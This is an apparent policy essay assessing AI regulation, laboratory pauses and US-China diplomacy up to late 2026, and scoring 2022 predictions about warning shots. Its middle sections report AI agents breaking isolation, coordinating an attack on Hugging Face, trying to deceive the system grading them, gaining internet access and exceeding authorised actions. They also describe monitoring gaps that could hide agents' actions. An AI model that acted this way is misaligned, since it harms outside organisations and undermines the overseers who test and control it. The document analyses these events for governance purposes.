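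If the company released nothing and used the model for AI research instead, the state laws would require little more than confidential summaries of its risk assessments. Yet a model that speeds up the development of its successor is one of the main things the pessimists feared. Of the five steps of restraint, all these laws belong mainly to the third, duties on developers who keep building. The power to block a release goes somewhat further, and could delay the developer's next system if lost sales left it unable to pay for that system.

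### Laws designed to suit a leading industry

Governments have taken the unusual step of giving frontier AI companies legal duties concerning a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. But most of these duties regulate how a company behaves and leave it to decide how capable its models become.

The politicians behind the California and Illinois laws have presented them as good for innovation as well as safety. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) promised to "boost innovation and protect public safety". The law also plans CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give more researchers access to compute. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker spoke of "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth", as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable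 for safety risks* (2026) reports. These remarks alone would not prove much, since politicians may describe any law as good for business to get it passed. But the texts of the laws are also mild, which fits Sandberg's rule that governments find it easy to ban what nobody really wants.

Even these laws have opponents in Washington. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs. Congress has not since passed a law overriding state AI laws.

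SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it, and all three states may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. A national law could therefore either replace the only binding American duties of this kind with stronger ones or remove them. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it would not replace these duties.

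### Whether national rules come before international ones

Supporters of these laws often see them as a first step toward international regulation. A government that has never regulated its own developers cannot credibly promise other governments that those developers will obey a treaty. It needs legal definitions, inspectors and courts, which usually develop domestically. Companies under national rules also have a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors.

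National restrictions on foreign bribery and CFCs preceded international ones. The United States prohibited its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977. American exporters complained that they were losing contracts to European rivals, some of whom could deduct bribes from their taxes, and the US government pressed other countries to follow. In 1997, members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, signed a convention against such bribes. The United States also banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American producers later supported international controls, partly so that foreign firms would have to accept them too.

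AI laws have begun to spread. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for others, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and in less than ten months two more states adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. A shared definition of a frontier model would be useful in a treaty. But New York gave up its ban on dangerous releases to match California, so copying can also weaken rules. And if an AI treaty came as long after the first national law as the bribery convention did, it would arrive in the 2040s.

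A company cannot escape the EU's rules for its products by moving its servers. It would have to give up European customers. Opponents argue that strict national rules mainly move development to other countries, but this is a weak argument against the laws that now exist. Some companies have kept particular products out of Europe. Meta, for example, withheld a new model there in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans could not use the model, but Meta continued developing it in the United States.

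A cap on training would be different, because a company could comply with it in one place and train the forbidden model in another. If California alone had a cap, the work could move to Texas within months, especially since many of the largest data centres are already outside California. A national American cap would be much harder to avoid, because the US government can restrict chip exports, leaving American developers few other places to do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. But it would not bind Chinese developers, who could continue at home with whatever chips they had.

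## What laboratories and governments did after the AI incidents of 2026

California and New York wrote their laws before the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers. Those incidents are a test of some predictions from October 2022. Soares argued then, based on the response to COVID-19, that a warning shot would change little in government. Several people who replied expected it to change the laboratories instead.

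### The predictions of October 2022

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, commented on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that he was unsure whether warning shots would ever occur. He mainly hoped that any that did would change the behaviour of large laboratories already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He had never counted on warning shots to bring victories in government policy.

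Shah objected that Soares seemed to assume a warning shot was supposed to make governments act. Shah saw one as evidence that the risk was real, which would lead to more alignment work and help advocates persuade AGI companies to adopt particular techniques. He agreed that it was unlikely to replace a technical solution.

Thomas Larsen, another alignment researcher, put numbers on a similar view. He gave a warning shot less than a 10% chance. If one happened, he saw an 80% chance that people would put more resources into alignment and be more cautious about capabilities, and if they did, a 70% chance that this would be enough to produce an aligned AGI in time. The combined probability is less than 5.6%. Larsen basically agreed with Soares about governments, but considered machine-learning researchers more important and probably much easier to persuade. He expected OpenAI to shift most of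 its resources to alignment, and counted about 100 researchers there working on capabilities and 30 on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, did not believe the figure of 30 and offered to bet against the 80% estimate.

The forecaster Eli Lifland asked a narrower question. Suppose the world is heading for an AI catastrophe. What is the chance that warning shots lead to a good future instead? He multiplied four rough estimates:

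- 75% that at least one warning shot happens
- 50% that the alignment community has a plan for reacting to it well
- 35% that the community has enough influence to get the plan carried out
- 5% that the plan, once carried out, averts the catastrophe

The product is 0.66%. Lifland thought this might sound low but was pretty high for a single way of reducing AI risk.

Once a warning shot has happened, Lifland's other three factors give 0.9% and Larsen's other two give 56%, a 64-fold difference. The gap is partly because Lifland considered only futures that would otherwise end badly, while Larsen's chain can include some that would have gone well anyway. They also disagreed about how much a good reaction would achieve. Even if Lifland had been certain of the plan and the influence, his answer would have been only 5%.

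### Whether the incidents were warning shots

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each was supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that the agents looked for ways to deceive the system that graded them. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances in order to help the group.

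The attack led to a wave of similar admissions, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Models at Anthropic, Meta and Google had also intruded on outside systems during tests, and in another case an AI system hacked the Australian government's portal for Medicare, the country's health scheme. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

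These were warning shots in Shah's sense, because they persuaded some influential people that the risk was real. They are a weaker test of Soares's argument, which he based on a pandemic that killed tens of millions of people. A break-in at a software company is a far smaller shock, and a government that does little about it might still act after a disaster. Lifland's standard was looser than either. He thought an event did not have to represent the alignment community's worst fears accurately, provided it frightened people and somebody had a plan ready.

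People also disagree about what the incidents revealed. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions two readings, that the technology is uncontrollable or that the whole industry was negligent, and considers the difference irrelevant. The difference matters a good deal for restraint, because people who blame negligence will ask for better containment of the agents, while those who blame the technology have a reason to ask for less capable ones.

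### The pauses

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length as 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The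 agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

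Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused cybersecurity tests with outside parties and had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

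These companies gave up time and probably money, though no law required it. But both of OpenAI's pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, were to repair safeguards, and training resumed once the company was satisfied with them. Amodei has said that gaining one or two years could be particularly valuable, and 25 days is 3% to 7% of that. The pauses probably delayed AGI by less than 25 days, since each covered only part of the company's work. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed its release but not its construction, and a company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

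OpenAI and Anthropic did not coordinate their pauses either, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. Each held back some training in August because it had lost control of agents and was fixing its own systems. Their rivals had promised nothing in return. A company has a much stronger motive to stop when its own agents have escaped than when AGI might be dangerous some years from now, so the pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop over the more distant danger.

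### Amodei's appeal

The clearest call for restraint came from Amodei (2026), the head of a laboratory, who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He added that progress would still seem fast. He asked for something like a speed limit, with tests and audits before developers pass certain levels of capability.

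In an earlier essay, Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two reasons for later supporting a slowdown. The first was that AI systems were becoming able to help build better AI systems, which might speed up progress until people could no longer understand or control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents only partly explain his change of mind.

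He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where they need it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, though checking compliance would be difficult.

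Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Altman replied that OpenAI would do the same, and that pacing had been a major subject inside the company for weeks. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. In April, Grace had questioned the failure of Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis to agree on a pause. By mid-September all four had publicly endorsed going slower, but they still did not agree on a pause. Musk's support was particularly weak. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. That would leave out Amodei's main request.

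In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but thought the details of Amodei's proposals did not work. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf pointed out that banks obey regulators because the state can punish them severely. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. Amodei seems to accept part of the point about the state, since *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, proposes principles for legislation.

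#### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic kept its promise within five weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of how the models work.

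OpenAI took nine weeks and gave less. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups. Apollo Research studies whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire analyses models during training, and Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

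Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the scheme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different, weaker promise it had made at the White House.

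Giving evaluators full access would still fall under information and testing, the second of the five steps of restraint. Evaluators can report that a training run is dangerous, but they cannot stop it. Their reports could still matter for a later agreement, because rivals who want to slow down together need someone inside each company whom the others believe.

### Washington chooses self-policing

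In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, President Trump took a small step towards oversight by ordering the creation of a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that the White House apparently moved away from oversight after the incidents.

On 29 September executives from Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to meet regularly, set safety standards and adopt four layers of checks:

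- controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the audits and has problems fixed

The first of these is a direct response to the summer's incidents. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that the accord has no means of enforcement, and Trump could only call it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on what the companies may build. The signatories coordinated on how to check their systems, but not on how fast to improve them.

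Trump has mostly spoken against guardrails. He rejected Amodei's slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Axios reported in September that he considered a strong, smart president the only guardrail AI needs. He praised the accord as self-policing, but he has also said that the government will strictly enforce existing laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. However, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation, which some industry leaders had requested.

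The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a group of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its first stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. It has told laboratories to report incidents and must submit a report within 120 days (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it has no authority from Congress. Clayton may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). In November the Justice Department announced a separate task force that concentrates on foreign states and criminals who misuse AI.

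Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that officials would respond to fear of AGI by demanding to have it first. The US government's response looks a lot like that, but the incidents probably didn't cause it, because the government already wanted to win the race. In the 2022 discussion, a reader, quanticle, warned that the US government would risk losing control of an AI to stay ahead of China. LawrenceC hoped instead that officials would take AI more seriously than COVID-19 because AI threatens the state. Trump's words fit quanticle's warning better than LawrenceC's hope.

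#### Investigations, a lawsuit and a proposed cap

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It can demand documents and testimony, and it might punish a company that misled the public about safety. But Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it is poor evidence of what the attack changed. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies against citing safety to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack, but neither inquiry restricts training.

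California went further in November. Its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". On 18 November Governor Newsom published recommendations that would let the state order a dangerous model shut down immediately in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists another proposed power, to cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

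Such a cap would be a binding limit within one state, the fourth of the five steps. Newsom had vetoed a milder bill in 2024, so either the incidents or the public alarm about them seems to have changed his position. For now these are only recommendations, and because he leaves office in January 2027, the legislature would have to pass them under his successor.

In Britain, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached similar conclusions on the same day. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites agents that escaped from tests and entered government systems, and lists controls on training and a "power to stop" among the gaps in British law. The committee can recommend such a power, but only the government and Parliament can create it.

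### How the predictions have done

The table scores each prediction on the evidence up to late November 2026, about four and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face.

| Who | Prediction or hope | What happened | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Governments will not respond well to a warning shot | A voluntary accord, inquiries, one state lawsuit and proposals for stricter rules | Mostly right, after a fairly small shock |
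| Hubinger | Laboratories that already worry about the risk will change their behaviour | Short pauses, outside evaluators and public support for slowing down | Right about the direction |
| Shah | More alignment work, and companies readier to adopt particular techniques | Evaluators now study alignment inside two laboratories; no measure of the total work | Partly right |
| Larsen | An 80% chance of much more alignment work and more caution about capabilities | Weeks of caution, with no sign that OpenAI moved most of its resources | Mostly wrong |
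| Lifland | A 0.66% chance that warning shots avert a catastrophe | A warning shot by his loose standard, and part of a plan | Too early to score |

Larsen's prediction would look more accurate if Amodei's essay counted as caution about capabilities. But Larsen predicted a shift in what companies do, and nobody has yet shown that any of them is improving its models more slowly, so Habryka seems to have been right to want the bet.

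If Lifland's first factor has come true, his forecast rises from 0.66% to about 0.9%. The second and third factors are harder to judge. METR was ready to move into a laboratory within weeks, which suggests that somebody had prepared. The alignment community had enough influence to get evaluators into the laboratory, but not enough to make anyone train smaller models.

Soares's score could still change. The American government restricted gain-of-function research about five years after the pandemic began, so a few months is a short time to judge its response to AI. The Super Intelligence Force should report by February 2027, and California's next legislature will decide whether to take up the cap. Both are domestic efforts, however, and Soares's original doubt was about global coordination.

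## Why there is still no binding international limit

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits what AI systems anyone may build, and no government has publicly proposed a draft of one. The EU's AI Act binds 27 countries, but it is the law of a single bloc, and it does not ban models for being too capable. The closest thing to a general treaty on AI is a convention that has not yet come into force.

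The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted this convention in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that its members had worked on it for two years with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States. China took no part. Parties must keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and must provide for oversight and transparency, for example by letting people know when AI has generated what they see. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

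Its exemptions remove most of what a limit on AGI would have to cover:

- National defence is outside the convention, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Parties must apply the duties to public bodies and to companies acting for them, but may choose how to address the risks from other companies.

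A laboratory could therefore train an AGI and study it in private without breaching the convention. One article requires each party to consider banning or suspending certain uses of AI, but each party decides for itself whether to do so, and the article does not address how capable a system is.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May, and Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) found that it was still the only one in September. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Signatures have been easier to get. The treaty table in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Armenia and Albania signed in 2026, and that the United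 States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed earlier.

Portfolio describes an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". States improve their reputations by signing a binding treaty, and by not ratifying it they delay the point when a conference of the parties begins to interpret the text and monitor how they apply it. Signing still has some legal effect, because signatories must not defeat a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify it.

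The UN General Assembly created two newer bodies in August 2025. A scientific panel of 40 experts summarises research on AI's benefits and risks, but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to exchange views, but has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Neither body covers military AI. The United States objected even to these bodies, and in February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

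### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's account of the May meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. By the autumn, AI was on the agenda. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports talks on AI in New York on 20 September, and the White House announced two results later that week.

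The first result was a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House fact sheet as saying the dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The second was a channel through which the two governments can warn each other of AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

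Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the test ban. The hotline itself did not limit any weapons. The White House does not want the new talks to lead to a limit. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the next stage to be an exchange between the United States and China of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Such an exchange belongs to the second of the five steps of restraint, well short of a cap.

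Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

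Chinese accounts are vaguer. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also recalls that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans. Bessent's version extends that idea to many more operations, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

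Even if both governments keep this agreement, it won't limit what laboratories in either country build, because it restricts only military uses of AI.

On that trip, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But Frudd (2026), writing for The Epoch Times in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reports that he also told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, provided the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. The second remark is unusually encouraging from Trump, but he made it offhand to a journalist and it commits nobody to anything.

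Trump, Xi and President Putin then issued a joint statement. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists the statement's subjects as UN reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and international courts, but not AI. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December in Miami.

#### China's answer to the call for a slowdown

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development but also for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development*, 2026). In an editorial, the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for the AI sector.

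These are objections to being contained, and they don't show whether China would slow down if the United States did. China says it favours international rules, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, headquartered in Shanghai. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster development of systems to manage AI's security risks. None of this is an offer to cap development, but nobody has publicly made China such an offer either.

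### Proposals from outside government

Campaigners and researchers have been more specific. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that no one may attempt and behaviours that no system may show. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting a system copy itself without permission. The Shenzhen understanding touches on the first example but has none of the enforcement that the signatories asked for, and only a few weeks remain before their deadline.

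A Future of Life Institute statement published in October 2025 went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, also signed. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not, although all three had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which required nothing of them. The prohibition would have outlawed what their companies were trying to build.

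The October statement doesn't explain who would enforce the prohibition. MIRI's governance team tried to work that out in a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition whose members accept these rules:

- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may go ahead under monitoring.
- Owners must register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can watch it.
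- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Members may act against anyone who tries to build superintelligence, with sanctions at first and force as a last resort.

People could keep using existing models, but the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very strict. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the cap, so someone with an unregistered cluster of the permitted size could not easily break the rule.

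The cap's weak point is that AI training can become more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year, a run at the cap could match Grok 4 after 5.7 years, or after 2.7 years if it falls 10× a year. The draft therefore also bans some research and lets a technical body adjust the thresholds. The research ban is probably the hardest part to accept, because governments would have to police what scientists study and publish as well as large data centers.

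MIRI now advocates a halt, which is surprising because its founder had thought one close to impossible. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was still pessimistic, and wrote that he would regard such a policy as a miracle. In January 2024 MIRI explained that it had shifted its priorities because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and because the public and officials were more receptive than it had expected. The old and new positions are consistent if a halt is unlikely but the alternatives are even less likely to work. But MIRI no longer treats the low odds of agreement as a reason to work on something else, which concedes much of what lc and Grace had argued in 2022.

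#### How inspectors could check

Inspectors would have to find the chips and then learn what the chips were doing. A register of new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. A server in a known place could check where a registered chip is by sending it a coded message that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so an answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers could locate it more precisely.

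In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a record of the weights of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check how the chips were used. The owner would have to show inspectors how the training produced those weights, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the training to check the owner's account.

Inspectors would not need to examine many chips. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors choose 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all of those 10,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this works only for registered chips. To find a hidden cluster, inspectors would depend on satellite images, electricity records, spies and defectors. No method reliably detects a copied model on a few machines or an idea in a researcher's head, and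 no rival governments have tried any of these inspections on each other.

### Four explanations

Rivalry between the United States and China is the usual explanation for the lack of a treaty. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. China had been renting computing power abroad to get around export controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites an estimate that such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of the country's advanced compute by the end of 2027. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute.

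But the two rivals keep some bargains. On 24 November, despite the new chip rules, China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium and other minerals as part of a trade truce. Each government can see whether the other is keeping the truce and can retaliate within days. A secret training run would be harder to detect, and if it produced a decisive lead, retaliation might come too late. Rivalry also doesn't explain why European governments, which are not racing one another to AGI, have been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's much weaker convention. Ordinary delay and reluctance to accept supervision seem to be enough to hold up ratification.

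A second possibility is that leaders don't believe in the danger. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA. His officials do see a threat, but not the one that worries the pessimists. Bessent feared cyberattacks that use Chinese models, and thought the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Staying ahead helps only if the laboratories can control the powerful AI they build.

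Belief in the pessimists' version has spread elsewhere. Meta is Yudkowsky's usual example of a careless developer, yet its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. But neither decides American policy, and Wang did not ask for a halt. The views of China's leaders are harder to judge, because "human control" can mean anything from censoring chatbots to preventing the loss of control over AGI.

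Doubts about verification do not seem to be the main reason there is no binding limit. If they were, there should be some sign that governments had tried to negotiate one and got stuck on inspections, as they did with biological weapons. The United States and China have not got that far. They reached the Shenzhen understanding without any public plan for checking compliance, probably because it demands so little. Doubts about verification may still discourage officials from starting negotiations, and verification would certainly become a problem if they did start.

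The remaining explanation is that governments have not seriously tried. The red lines, the prohibition and the draft agreement all came from outside government. Leaders have also preferred easier subjects. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told The Straits Times that farm trade was relatively straightforward compared with AI and chips (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Agreement takes time even on familiar dangers. The American and Chinese armed forces have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and The Korea Times describes progress as slow.

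Nobody has really tried to set a limit, but this does not excuse governments, which presumably would have tried if they had wanted one. The pessimists can say they expected this unwillingness. The failure to try is a separate explanation only where officials want a limit but assume that others would refuse, which is the mistake Krueger attributed to developers. Nobody has shown that this is true of the White House, and Trump and his advisers say openly that they want to win.

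The record therefore best fits a combination of rivalry and disbelief in the danger, at least for the United States. Better inspection technology alone would not change the position of a government that thinks it is ahead and that the danger is manageable. A change of mind about the danger might do much more, and could happen faster than a change in the balance of power.

### Whether alarm has fed the race

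Bessent argues that because foreign models are dangerous, American laboratories should push their own models forward to stay ahead. This is close to what Yudkowsky expected from frightened officials.

But the administration already wanted to win before the summer's incidents, and the November chip rules are not clear evidence of alarm about AGI either. They followed the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with an alleged Chinese spy. According to The Straits Times' account of China's response, both helped those in Washington who wanted tighter controls. The rules owed more to fear of China than to fear of AGI. The months of greatest alarm also brought the incident channel and the plan to exchange testing methods, neither of which he had predicted.

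His worry fits the exchange between Amodei and Beijing better. Amodei wanted democracies to slow down without losing their lead, so he asked for restrictions on China in the same essay, and Chinese officials and state media saw this as an attempt to hold their country back. A warning can increase suspicion even when the person giving it wants less racing. It is hard to see how Amodei could have avoided this, because China objects to the lead he thinks would make a slowdown safe for the United States. Yudkowsky was right about the argument officials would use, but there is little sign so far that alarm has made them race faster than they would have anyway.

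### What the absence of a treaty proves

The lack of a treaty looks like strong support for the pessimists, but Bayes' rule suggests otherwise. The rule says that evidence changes the odds between two views according to how strongly each view predicted it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the pessimists are right ÷ chance of the evidence if they are wrong)

Suppose pessimists see no chance of a treaty by the end of 2026 and the hopeful see a 10% chance. The absence of a treaty is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely if the pessimists are right. Someone who began with even odds should now give the pessimists a 52.6% chance of being right, and someone who began at 80% should move to 81.6%.

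A chance of 10% is not unreasonably low for the hopeful view, given that the global treaties compared earlier took at least six years from the first formal proposal. The absence would mean more to people who had expected quicker results:

| Chance of a treaty by the date in question, on the hopeful view | Ratio in favour of pessimism if there is none | Pessimism after starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
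| 10% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% |

The lower rows would become relevant if, say, 2036 arrived without the treaty that optimists had expected by then.

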